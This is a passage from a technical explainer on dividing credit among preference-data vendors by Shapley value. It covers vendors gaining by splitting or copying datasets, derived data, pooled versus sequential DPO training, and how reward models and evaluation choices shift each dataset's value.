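| Two owners with two units each | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Second owner split into two firms | 0.4375 | 0.500 |
| Both owners split | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The first owner can recover the loss only by splitting too, which leaves four companies doing the work of two.

Lee and colleagues call this a "shell company attack". It affects the group Shapley value, which is the ordinary formula with each group as one player. They prove a general result for data drawn independently from one distribution. Write $g(s)$ for the average gain in utility when a dataset of $s$ points gets one more. Splitting a group in two raises its expected total value if, at every size,

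$$g(s)-g(s+1)\;>\;g(s+1)-g(s+2).$$

This requires the gains from extra data to shrink by smaller and smaller amounts, as they do along most learning curves that level off. In the example, the gain drops by 0.25 from the first unit to the second, and by 0.125 from the second to the third. If successive units added 4, 3, 2 and 1 points instead, returns would still diminish, but by the same amount each time, and splitting would change nothing.

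Preference datasets don't always supply more of the same kind of data, and vendors like A, B and C gain by merging rather than splitting. The team games used to prove Shapley's theorem show why. With three players, only the three-way team affects the gain from splitting or merging, because a company that holds two of the three places gets two thirds of that team's worth, and a merged company gets half. In the example with two owners, the three-way team is worth 0.1875 after the split, so the two firms together gain a sixth of that, about 0.031. Among A, B and C it is worth −1, so any two vendors together gain a sixth of a point by merging. The developer therefore can't assume that all vendors will want to split.

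Splitting one contributor into two can raise its total share enough to change who ranks first. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands and divided imaginary royalties by Shapley value. They then split Google's logos into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. Both brands' total shares rose substantially, and both overtook Vodafone even for images made from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

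Changing the semivalue helps only partly. Under the Banzhaf value, the two firms get 0.469 between them, the same as before the split, because merging or separating two players doesn't change their combined value. The first owner still drops to 0.422. The values then add up to less than 0.9375, and if the developer scales them up to pay out the full amount, the two firms get 0.493 and profit from the split.

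*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no rule can give every submitted identity its exact Shapley value and also ensure, in all games where more data never hurts, that a provider can't gain by using several identities. It concludes that submitted identities are the wrong players when providers can invent them.

### Adding up the values of single comparisons

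Lee and colleagues start from a different requirement, which they call faithfulness: a group's value must not depend on how the remaining data is divided. To this they add versions of Shapley's four axioms, with symmetry and the null-player condition applied to a group's members instead of the group as a whole. Only one rule satisfies all five conditions. It makes every data point a player, computes the individual Shapley values $\phi_i$, and adds up those of the points in the group $G$:

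$$\mathrm{FGSV}(G)=\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i.$$

The Faithful Group Shapley Value (FGSV) is the only value that satisfies the axioms. If every point forms its own group, the axioms reduce to Shapley's, so each point $i$ must get $\phi_i$. Suppose some points then form a group $G$ while the others stay separate. The others keep their values by faithfulness, so by efficiency $G$ gets the rest of the total, which is the sum of its members' values. By faithfulness, $G$ gets the same amount however the other points are grouped.

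In the two-owner example, each unit is worth a quarter of 0.9375, or 0.234. An owner of two units gets 0.469 under any company structure. On the logo data, the brands' shares also stayed stable when Google and Sprite split.

A vendor might still object to the rule because the sums of members' values could differ between A and B, even though the two are interchangeable as whole datasets. Lee and colleagues point out that a group can even have a value of zero as a single player and a non-zero value under their rule. A vendor who had carefully assembled a balanced dataset could reasonably say that the developer bought the whole collection and that nobody would train on half of it.

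For preference data, the bigger obstacle is the amount of computation. The rule needs utilities for subsets of individual comparisons, and A, B and C contain 100,000 comparisons. Lee and colleagues' approximation avoids evaluating every subset, but for a group that makes up a fixed share of $n$ data points, it still needs on the order of $n$ utility evaluations times a power of $\log n$. That is roughly 100,000 alignment runs or more, compared with seven when the datasets are the players. Their accuracy tests used up to 256 players and 20,000 evaluations, in an artificial game where each evaluation was a quick calculation. Tamine and colleagues' shortcut of training one model per source doesn't help either, because each comparison would become a source and need its own model.

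Many of the subsets would also be too small to train on sensibly. Lee and colleagues suggest topping them up to a minimum size with uninformative examples, such as real inputs with shuffled labels. For preference data, the equivalent would be triples in which a coin toss decides the preferred response.

As a compromise that takes less computation, the developer could split all the data into random blocks of 10,000 comparisons. A would then have six blocks, B three and C one. With the shortcut, the developer would need only ten models for these ten players, and a vendor would gain nothing by dividing its blocks between two companies. However, a vendor could still submit the same comparisons twice.

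### Copies of the same data

A contributor can increase their share by copying data, which takes almost no effort and requires no false judgements. Agarwal and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two sellers offer identical data and each gets half of the revenue. If one of them lists the data a second time, the revenue is split equally among three identical datasets, so that seller gets two thirds and the other gets one third.

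Suppose B's vendor registers an exact copy of B under another name, and the copy adds nothing to a model that already has B. Only the version that joins first earns credit. The earlier of two versions tends to join sooner than a single version would, so B's vendor more often earns credit for joining early, when B adds the most value.

| Shapley values, with copies counted for their vendor | A | B | C |
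|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 4.17 | 4.17 | 3.67 |
| B copied once | 3.25 | 4.83 | 3.92 |
| C copied once | 4.42 | 4.42 | 3.17 |

If B's vendor submits a copy of B, A's vendor loses credit because A overlaps with B. C's vendor would lose credit by copying C, because C adds more when combined with other datasets than it does alone. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which datasets can be added, and with a second copy, C tends to first appear earlier, when fewer other datasets are present. As a vendor adds more copies, its total credit approaches the gain from its dataset alone, which is 6 for B and 2 for C.

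Han and colleagues worked out which semivalues resist copying. Let $w_c^{(0)}$ be the weight on a player's average contribution to coalitions of $c$ others, and let $w_c^{(k)}$ be the total weight on that same contribution after the player has added $k$ copies. Copying never pays exactly when, for every $k$ and every size $p$,

$$\sum_{c=0}^{p}w_c^{(0)}\ \ge\ \sum_{c=0}^{p}w_c^{(k)}.$$

The condition requires that copies not increase the total weight on small coalitions. With three players, one copy changes the Shapley weights from 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, which violates the condition at $p=0$. The Banzhaf and leave-one-out rules both satisfy it. The Banzhaf weights stay at 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 after one copy and shrink with more copies, and the leave-one-out weights fall to zero after one copy because removing either version leaves the other in place.

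The theorem assumes that the game is submodular, meaning that a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, and that a copy adds nothing where another version is already present. C breaks the first assumption. The second can fail too, because training on the same comparisons twice can move a model further than training on them once. Small edits to the copies matter less, because if each edited copy adds at most $\varepsilon$ where another version is present, $k$ of them bring at most $(k+1)\varepsilon$ more than exact copies would.

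Agarwal and colleagues instead reduce a seller's Shapley value according to how closely the data resembles everyone else's. In their example, this cuts the copying seller's total from 18% of the revenue to 9%, so copying no longer pays. But two honest sellers with identical data also get only 18% each, and nobody receives the rest. They prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the revenue and resist copying. A similarity penalty would also be awkward for preference data, because two triples with the same prompt and responses but opposite verdicts look almost identical even though they train the model in opposite directions.

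Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, make it expensive to submit copies of a dataset under extra identities. Everyone who contributes data to their market must also submit a task and pay a participation fee for a model that performs it, so each identity adds a fee. This suits hospitals that pool their records to train a shared diagnostic model, but vendors who sell comparisons to a developer may have no use for the model. The proof also assumes that datasets become more useful when combined with others, which is untrue of A and B, although the paper notes that this assumption isn't strictly necessary.

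None of this protects a vendor from theft. If a competitor, D, resells B's comparisons as its own, the Shapley value gives B and D 2.42 points each, the Banzhaf value gives them 2.13 each, and leave-one-out gives them nothing. A rule can resist copying in Han and colleagues' sense and still give a thief credit or leave the victim with none. Valuing each comparison separately and adding up the results doesn't help, because every stolen comparison becomes another player. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, but they call this ad hoc and consider a general defence against both copying and splitting an open problem.

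### Data built on other data

Much derived data is neither stolen nor an exact copy. For example, firm D might take B's prompts, have a language model write new responses and use another model to pick the better one. The resulting comparisons can be useful, but the ordinary Shapley value also counts orders in which D joins before B, as if D's data could have existed without B's. For the same reason, the raw-data suppliers in *Rethinking Data Value* can receive only half of the total when a second provider copies every dataset.

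One remedy is to average only over orders in which B comes before D, so that D gets zero if it adds nothing new. But averaging over all such orders gives B 4.83 points, up from 4.17 before D appeared, and leaves A with 3.25. B gains because D has more possible positions when B comes early, so B comes early in more of the remaining orders. B's vendor could therefore still profit from a worthless spin-off, even if its origin is fully documented. Asymmetric Data Shapley, the method of *Rethinking Data Value*, avoids this by putting D in a later group than A, B and C, which then keep their original values.

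Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, combine fixed rules about order with an adjustable weight $\lambda_i$ for each player. The probability of an allowed order $\pi$ is

$$p(\pi)\ \propto\ \prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M(S_t)|}{\sum_{k\in M(S_t)}\lambda_k},$$

where $\pi_t$ is the player in position $t$, $S_t$ contains the first $t$ players, and $M(S_t)$ contains those members of $S_t$ from which no other member derives. A higher weight tends to push a player later. With equal weights, all allowed orders are equally likely, so B gets 4.83. As D's weight grows without limit, D moves to the end of every order and B's value returns to 4.17.

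The paper's main experiment had eight data providers, each with 100 images of handwritten digits. One owned the original images, another altered them, and four used generative models to make new ones. The last two were a copier and a "poisoner" that copied images and scrambled their labels. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit. Simply splitting the data into original and synthetic still left the copier with a positive value, but using the full record of who had used whose data could make it negative. This is good evidence that detailed records matter, but the classifier was far simpler than a language model and the experimenters knew where every image came from.

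Records of real preference data are likely to be patchier. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) handles uncertain or circular claims about precedence by making an order less likely, rather than impossible, when it violates them. With equal player weights, an order's probability is proportional to $e^{-\beta V}$, where $V$ is the total strength of the claims it violates and $\beta$ sets the penalty. If the claim that B precedes D has strength 1 and D adds nothing new, D gets 2.42 points at $\beta=0$, 1.30 at $\beta=1$ and 0.23 at $\beta=3$. No downstream test can identify the right $\beta$, so the paper recommends reporting the values over a range, although a payment contract would still need a single number.

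Restricting the order can also disadvantage the original supplier. *Rethinking Data Value* considers a firm that audits the labels in somebody else's dataset. If the audit is worthless without the data, the ordinary Shapley value splits the credit for the improvement equally between the auditor and the data's owner. When the data must come first, the auditor gets all the credit. Likewise, if D's AI-written comparisons improved the model by three points but were useless without B, requiring B to come first would give D all three points, and B's vendor would have to recover any share through a licence fee.

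## Defining what it means to train on a group of datasets

Each score in the developer's table belongs to a model, but "the model aligned on A and C" could mean several things. The developer could mix the two datasets and train once, train on A and then on C, or train on C and then on A. The resulting models could all get different scores on the same test. $v(S)$ is therefore not well defined until the developer chooses a rule for training a model on every coalition $S$, including coalitions whose models nobody intends to deploy.

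Researchers have considerable freedom in defining a coalition's model. Tamine and colleagues first defined it as the result of aligning on the union of the coalition's datasets, then switched to training on the datasets one after another. They preferred the second procedure because its mathematical structure reduces the computation needed for valuation, not because developers usually train that way.

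### Pooled and sequential training

In pooled training, the developer combines all the triples in the coalition and does one alignment run. The run starts from the base policy $\pi_0$, which also stays the reference policy throughout. If source $i$ has $n_i$ triples and a loss of $\mathcal{L}_i$, the run minimises

$$\sum_{i\in S}\frac{n_i}{\sum_{j\in S}n_j}\,\mathcal{L}_i(\pi;\pi_0).$$

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss for mixed helpfulness and safety data in the same way, with the sampling ratio as the weight. A dataset's influence on a pooled model therefore depends on which other datasets are in the pool. C's 10,000 triples have 100% of the weight when C is used alone, 25% when it is pooled with B, 14% with A, and 10% with both.

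Sequential training has one stage per source. The developer aligns the base policy on the first source, freezes a copy of the result, and uses it as both the starting point and the reference policy for the second source. This continues until the sources run out:

$$\pi^{(0)}=\pi_0,\qquad \pi^{(k)}\in\arg\min_{\pi}\,\mathcal{L}_{\sigma_k}\big(\pi;\pi^{(k-1)}\big),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the source in stage $k$. Each stage sees only its own source's triples. (These stages are real training runs, unlike the imaginary joining orders in the Shapley formula.) The penalty for drifting also works differently. In a pooled run it always pulls the model back towards $\pi_0$, but in a sequential run it pulls towards the most recent model, so small drifts can accumulate.

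The two rules agree on the base policy and on every single-source model, but they can differ on any model trained on two or more sources. Those models make up four of the eight entries in the table for A, B and C, and 502 of the 512 entries for nine sources.

### An example with two responses

Take a single prompt with two possible responses, and a base policy that gives each a probability of 0.5. A source compares these responses many times and prefers the first in a share $p$ of its triples. Write $\Delta$ for the log-policy ratio of the first response minus that of the second. The average DPO loss is then

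$$-p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=p$. In terms of odds, this means

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training to the exact optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds by a factor that depends only on $p$ and $\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and a source that prefers the first response 70% of the time, the odds rise from 1 to 7/3, so the first response has a probability of 0.70.

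If a second source has identical preferences, the pooled data still favours the first response 70% of the time, so pooled training still gives 0.70. In sequential training, the second stage starts from odds of 7/3 and multiplies them by 7/3 again, which gives odds of 49/9 and a probability of 49/58, or about 0.845.

Suppose instead that the first response wins only 30% of the comparisons in the second source. If the first source is nine times as large, the pooled share is $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$. In sequential training, the odds factors 7/3 and 3/7 cancel, and the probability returns to 0.50 regardless of the sources' sizes.

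| Sources | Probability after pooled training | Probability after sequential training |
|---|---|---|
| One 70% source | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Two identical 70% sources | 0.70 | 0.845 |
| Three identical 70% sources | 0.70 | 0.927 |
| 70% and 30%, equal sizes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 30%, first nine times larger | 0.66 | 0.50 |

IPO shows the same pattern with different numbers. Its optimum is at $\beta\Delta=2p-1$, so with $\beta=1$ one 70% source gives a probability of about 0.60. Adding a second identical source leaves that probability unchanged in pooled training but raises it to 0.69 in sequential training. The pooled value of $\Delta$ is the size-weighted average of the values the sources would produce separately, and the sequential value is their sum.

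Whether averaging or adding makes more sense depends on what the sources measure. If two vendors surveyed the same population, the second survey is further evidence that 70% of people prefer the first response, and gives no reason to raise that probability to 0.845. If one vendor compared helpfulness and the other safety, training should arguably favor a response that wins on both more strongly than a response that wins on only one.

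The conflict arises when sources compare responses to the same prompt. If no two sources shared a prompt, and training on one prompt didn't affect the answers to others, the two rules could produce the same model. But language models generalise from one prompt to another, so the rules may produce different models even when the sources share no prompts.

### Size, copies and credit

Suppose a test awards one point for every percentage point by which the first response's probability exceeds 50%. The Shapley values for the two-source cases are:

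| Sources | Pooled training | Sequential training |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical 70% sources | 10 and 10 | 17.2 and 17.2 |
| 70% and 30%, first nine times larger | 28 and −12 | 20 and −20 |

Under pooled training, the larger source gets 28 points because it mostly overrides the smaller one, whose negative value is closer to zero for the same reason. Exact sequential training gives the two sources equal and opposite values. A vendor who spent nine times as much on judgements might find this unfair, but the rule also stops a large vendor from outweighing a small one just by delivering more judgements.

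Under exact sequential training, a source's effect depends on the recorded proportion, regardless of how many triples are behind it. Seven verdicts out of ten have the same effect as 70,000 out of 100,000. This makes it more important that DPO has no finite target for unanimous verdicts, since three triples that happen to agree could outweigh all the other sources. The problem is worst when every triple is its own player, because a single triple is always unanimous. IPO caps each source's factor at $e^{1/\beta}$.

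Copies also affect the trained policy. Under exact sequential training, each registered copy multiplies the odds again, and so would splitting one dataset at random between two companies. Either can move the model's probability from 0.70 to 0.845 without any new judgements. Han and colleagues' assumption that copies are redundant therefore fails, and even a semivalue that resists copying under that assumption, such as the Banzhaf value, could reward copying.

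Pooled training doesn't automatically satisfy the assumption either. In the nine-to-one example, adding a second copy of the opposing source doubles that source's weight and lowers the probability from 0.66 to about 0.63. The copy is redundant only if the developer removes duplicates before training. Deleting repeated triples is fairly easy in a pooled dataset, but before sequential training the developer would also have to decide which source's stage keeps them.

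### How far apart the rules are in practice

Real training stops long before the exact optimum, so the gap could be smaller than these examples suggest. Tamine and colleagues measured it on SmolLM-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. They divided UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with scored responses, into sources according to where the prompts came from. They then used IPO to train on coalitions of three, six and nine sources. For each coalition, they trained on all the sources pooled together and on the sources one after another in three different orders, and they ran every configuration with three random seeds.

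For each held-out triple, a model's gap is the log-probability it gives the preferred response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. The difference between two models is the absolute difference between their gaps, averaged over the triples. The table shows the largest difference between pooled training and any of the three sequential orders. The ratio is that number divided by the largest difference between repeats of the same procedure, so a ratio of 1 would mean that changing the rule changes the model no more than changing the seed does.

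| Sources in the coalition | Pooled against sequential | Repeats of one procedure | Ratio | Opposite rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 3.0% |

The rules produced similar models here, and the models ranked the two responses differently on at most 3% of held-out pairs. Agreement on rankings is somewhat weak evidence, though, because two models that training had barely changed would both keep most of the base policy's rankings. The ratio also rises with the number of sources. Since the sources have different prompts, the experiment provides little evidence about vendors who judge the same responses and disagree.

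Results on a larger model are less reassuring. Huang and colleagues aligned a version of Llama 3 on safety and helpfulness data, both one after the other and together. They built the preference data three times, sampling 16, 32 or 64 responses per prompt.

| Responses sampled per prompt | Helpfulness win rate, sequential | Helpfulness win rate, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39.6% | 54.4% |
| 32 | 34.4% | 53.0% |
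| 64 | 46.4% | 54.3% |

The model scored 50% before alignment, so sequential training made it less helpful and simultaneous training made it slightly more helpful. Both left it harmless on more than 97% of the safety test. A helpfulness gap of 8 to 19 points is too large for a developer to treat the two rules as interchangeable, at least when the sources conflict this much.

### Forgetting and the order of stages

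A model can lose in a later stage what it learned in an earlier one. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, using two-stage DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the first-stage model as the reference policy for the second stage, and trained four pairs of objectives in both orders. After each stage they measured the margin, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the preferred and rejected responses in the log-ratio of the trained policy to the original base policy.

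When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness, the helpfulness margin fell by 69%. In the other order, the harmlessness margin fell by 24%. This looks like a strong order effect, but the final margins tell a different story:

| Dataset and objective | After its own stage alone | Final margin if trained first | Final margin if trained second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
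| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 4.05 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.93 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 14.07 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 8.20 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 5.33 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

In the first pair, the harmlessness data lowered the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether it came first or second. Much of what looks like forgetting is therefore an effect that one dataset has on the other's objective in either order, and a Shapley value should count it. Order mattered more in some other cases, such as coherence, but each configuration used a single random seed, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is noise.

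The UltraFeedback rows resemble the copying example. Instruction following and honesty reward similar responses, and training on honesty nearly doubled the margin on instruction following, from 8.2 to 15.1. The share of pairs on which the model improved over the base policy rose only from 85.1% to 87.8%. Some of the increase in margin may come from extra training, because DPO keeps widening the margin as long as it runs.

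The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets in the first pair shared less than 1% of their prompts, and Bhandari and colleagues found no preference pairs with reversed labels. The two datasets still affected each other strongly, so a developer can't assume that datasets are independent just because they share few prompts.

Longer sequences can cause far more forgetting. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on six preference tasks in turn. After plain sequential training, the model's average score from a language-model judge was 39.7, compared with 57.0 after joint training on all six tasks. Each stage also included supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate given answers), which probably caused some of the forgetting. Mixing in old examples raised the final score to 49.1, but performance on earlier tasks still fell by an average of 6.7 points in one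 task order and 3.4 in the reverse order.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, report outright collapse after 15 stages. They adapted an earlier sequential method to fit their data and computing budget, and compared two opposite orders:

| Base model | Average score before training | After 15 stages | After 15 stages, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.8 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 52.4 | 23.1 | 14.8 |

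These results are a reason not to extrapolate from the small gaps on SmolLM-135M. They don't show that sequential training must fail at this length, because they are single runs of an adapted baseline in a paper that proposes a competing method.

The full set of sources needs the longest sequence, and the Shapley values add up to the score for that set. Suppose forgetting reduced the score for A, B and C together from 12 points to 9 and left the rest of the table unchanged. Each dataset's Shapley value would fall by one point, whichever dataset had caused the forgetting, giving values of 3.17, 3.17 and 2.67.

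### What a contract should name

If the deployed model came from a pooled run, the contract should specify pooled training, so that the Shapley values add up to the improvement in the model the developer sells. Under a sequential rule, they would add up to the improvement in a different model, which the developer may never release. The developer can still use sequential training to estimate the pooled scores with less compute, but should tell the vendors that the results are estimates. As one check, the developer can compare the deployed model's score with that of a model trained sequentially on all the sources, which takes little extra compute because the deployed model already exists.

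A developer that aligns its models in stages, perhaps with helpfulness first and safety last, has good reason to specify sequential training in the contract. The contract also needs to specify the order, because order can affect the result of finite training, even though it wouldn't matter under exact optimisation. Tamine and colleagues fix one order for all nine sources and skip the absent ones when training on a smaller coalition. If the order is A, B, C, the model for A and C trains on A and then on C. Averaging the scores from several orders would be fairer to vendors who worry that later training will overwrite the effect of their data, but it would require more training runs.

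Both rules leave further settings open:

- **The strength $\beta$.** At $\beta=0.1$, the exact DPO optimum for a single 70% source has odds of $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1. Practical runs stop far short of this, so the result depends heavily on both $\beta$ and the stopping point. Tamine and colleagues used 0.1 and Bhandari and colleagues used 0.3.
- **The length of training.** An epoch is one pass through the data. With batches of 32 triples, an epoch on A takes 1,875 updates and an epoch on C about 310. If every stage has the same number of epochs, size matters again even under sequential training, because C has fewer updates in which to approach its optimum. If every stage has the same number of updates, the model sees each of C's triples six times as often as each of A's.
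- **The weight of each source.** Tamine and colleagues kept the sources' original sizes. A developer could instead sample equally from each source during pooled training, which would raise C's weight in the full set from 10% to a third.
- **The checkpoint rule.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from partway through training. Tamine and colleagues trained for up to three epochs per source and kept the checkpoint that had moved the largest share of that source's validation triples in the right direction.

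The checkpoint rule can affect credit. It ranks checkpoints by how many triples improved and uses the size of the improvements only to break ties, so an early checkpoint with many small improvements can beat a later one with fewer but larger improvements. In sequential training, the developer applies the rule after every stage, using only the current source's validation triples. When C comes last, the developer could therefore keep a checkpoint that has lost most of what the model learned from A and B.

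## Fixing the evaluation task that scores each group

Once the contract says how to train a model on every coalition, the developer still has to turn each of the eight models into a number. The utility is the result of one evaluation protocol $\mathcal V$, which the developer applies to every model in the same way:

$$v(S)=\mathcal V(\pi_S).$$

Shapley values depend only on differences between the scores of different groups of datasets. Suppose the developer scores the model trained on dataset A in March and the model trained on A and C in May, and the provider of the AI judge updates it in April. C's measured contribution then includes the effect of the update. To prevent this, the protocol has to fix the prompts, the method of obtaining responses, the scorer, the scale and the baseline.

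### Prompts as hidden weights

Most protocols average a score over $M$ prompts. Each prompt $x$ then defines a small game of its own, with utility $v_x(S)$, and additivity gives

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac1M\sum_{x}\phi_i(v_x).$$

A source's value is therefore its average value over the prompts. A test with 90 helpfulness prompts and 10 safety prompts implicitly weights helpfulness nine to one. The spread of $\phi_i(v_x)$ across prompts, which the developer can calculate without training anything, shows how much the value might change with another draw of prompts.

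Tamine and colleagues changed their evaluation prompts between versions of their paper. The first version used 128 UltraFeedback prompts from outside the four sources being valued. The revision used 512 held-out prompts from the nine sources being valued, drawn from a pool with at most 256 per source. Outside prompts test what a model learns from a dataset in general. Prompts from the sources are closer to what each dataset covers, but they favour sources whose kind of prompt is common in the test. Either choice is defensible, so the contract has to specify which one to use.

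### Three ways to score a model

The most direct utility is the average reward of the responses that the model writes:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Here $r$ can be a reward model or any other scorer. Tamine and colleagues used this utility in their first version. It scores the responses users would see, including ones the base policy would never have generated. Its main weakness is sampling noise. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 128 single responses has a standard error of about 0.09, and the gaps between coalitions may be no larger than that.

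Noise in the scores also carries over into the Shapley values. In the running example, A's Shapley value exceeds C's by half a point. If each of the eight scores had an independent standard error of 1 point, the difference between A's and C's values would also have a standard error of 1 point, which is twice the difference itself.

Accuracy on held-out preferences can be measured without sampling responses from the model. For each held-out triple, the developer checks whether the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, and the utility is the share of triples on which it does. This takes little compute, is repeatable and needs no reward model. But it does need preference labels, and if A's annotators supply them, a model scores higher for agreeing with those annotators. The model may also be very unlikely to write either response. Longer responses tend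 to have lower total probability, so length can affect which response gets the higher probability.

In their revision, Tamine and colleagues chose a third method, the reward of the best-scored response in a fixed set. For each prompt, they sampled 16 candidate responses from the base policy, each at most 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and used the same 16 for every coalition. For each coalition $S$, they selected the candidate $\hat y_S(x)$ that its model scored highest, then averaged the rewards of the selected candidates.

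Fixing the candidates removes differences that come only from sampling. It also reduces the number of responses a reward model has to rate. With 16 candidates for each of 512 prompts, there are only $512\times16=8{,}192$, compared with 262,144 if each of the 512 coalitions sampled one new response per prompt. Fixed candidates also suit the shortcut of training one model per source, which can score complete responses but can't write new ones.

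However, the base policy has to produce the good response first. If none of the 16 answers to a dangerous request is a refusal, C can't earn credit on that prompt for teaching the model to refuse. The 64-token limit also prevents the task from measuring what a dataset teaches about the later parts of a long answer.

These utilities can lead to different conclusions about the same models. For example, a prompt might have a good response worth 1 and a poor response worth 0. The base policy gives the good response a probability of 0.2, training on A raises it to 0.4, and training on C raises it to 0.6. Exact sequential training on A and C multiplies the base odds by the factor for each, which raises the probability to 0.8.

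| Utility | none | A | C | A, C | Value of A | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reward of the best-scored response | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Held-out preference accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Although A doubles the chance of a good answer, it gets no credit under two of the three utilities because it never changes which response is more probable. This difference between the utilities shrinks somewhat over hundreds of prompts, since the same small shift in probability will change the order on prompts where the two responses start close together. A dataset that makes many small improvements can still score better under average reward than under the other two.

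### Scale and baseline

Reward models use different numerical scales. Tamine and colleagues therefore standardise each one, with the mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of its rewards over all 8,192 prompt-candidate pairs:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}.$$

With a single reward model, standardising the scores doesn't change the shares. The $\mu_r$ term cancels in every marginal contribution, and dividing by $\sigma_r$ scales all the values equally. Standardising matters when the developer adds scores from several reward models. Suppose the first model has a standard deviation of 4 and gives values of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for C, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.5 and gives 0.1 for A and 0.3 for C. Adding the raw values gives 2.1 for A and 1.3 for C. Adding the standardised values gives 0.70 for A and 0.85 for C, which puts C ahead.

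The mean and standard deviation used to standardise rewards must also be the same for every coalition. If the developer standardised each coalition's rewards separately, every coalition would average zero, and every Shapley value would be zero. Even when rewards are standardised correctly, a Shapley value of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation within a candidate pool of one base policy's own responses, so values for different base policies aren't directly comparable.

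The base policy's score, $v(\emptyset)$, needs to be measured with the same care. Adding a constant to all eight scores doesn't change any dataset's Shapley value, but an error in the base policy's score alone is split equally among the three datasets. If the developer tested the base policy with an extra safety instruction that raised its score by 1.5 points, and tested the other seven models without it, each dataset's Shapley value would be half a point too low.

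### How far to trust the scorer

Reward models are much better at some tasks than at others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested more than 100 of them on 1,865 prompts. In most of the test, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

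Uneven accuracy of this kind can shift credit. Suppose a scorer compares two responses and picks the wrong one with probability $e$, whichever is better. A true win rate of $w$ then appears as $e+(1-2e)w$, so every difference between coalitions is multiplied by $1-2e$. If $e$ is the same everywhere, the shares don't change. But if the scorer errs on 10% of safety prompts and 30% of helpfulness prompts, safety gains keep 80% of their size and helpfulness gains only 40%. If we treat the helpfulness and safety scores in the running game as win rates, A and B would fall to 1.93 points each and C to 2.93, so C would take the lead only because the scorer is better at recognising what C teaches.

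High benchmark accuracy is also weak evidence of how a reward model behaves on unfamiliar responses. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models whose scores differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The policy's performance collapsed after reinforcement learning with one of them, while the other gave a very different outcome. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether benchmark rankings of reward models for individual users' tastes predict which ones are best at picking from several responses. The rank correlation was 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for two others. Malik and colleagues warn that the top-scoring reward model on their benchmark won't necessarily train the best model.

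Valuation is less exposed to this problem than training, because nothing in it pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Using a fixed pool of the base policy's responses reduces the exposure further. The problem returns if a vendor used the same reward model to label its data, or tailored the data to it. Even in research, it can be hard to keep the reward model independent of the data. One of the three reward models that Tamine and colleagues used, UltraRM, comes from the paper that introduced UltraFeedback, the data they were valuing.

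Language models prompted to act as judges have problems of their own. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human verdicts, the judges agreed with the humans 79% to 85% of the time. Two judges who guessed would also agree fairly often, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa,

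$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The size of the drop is probably due partly to ties, which the raw percentages exclude. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

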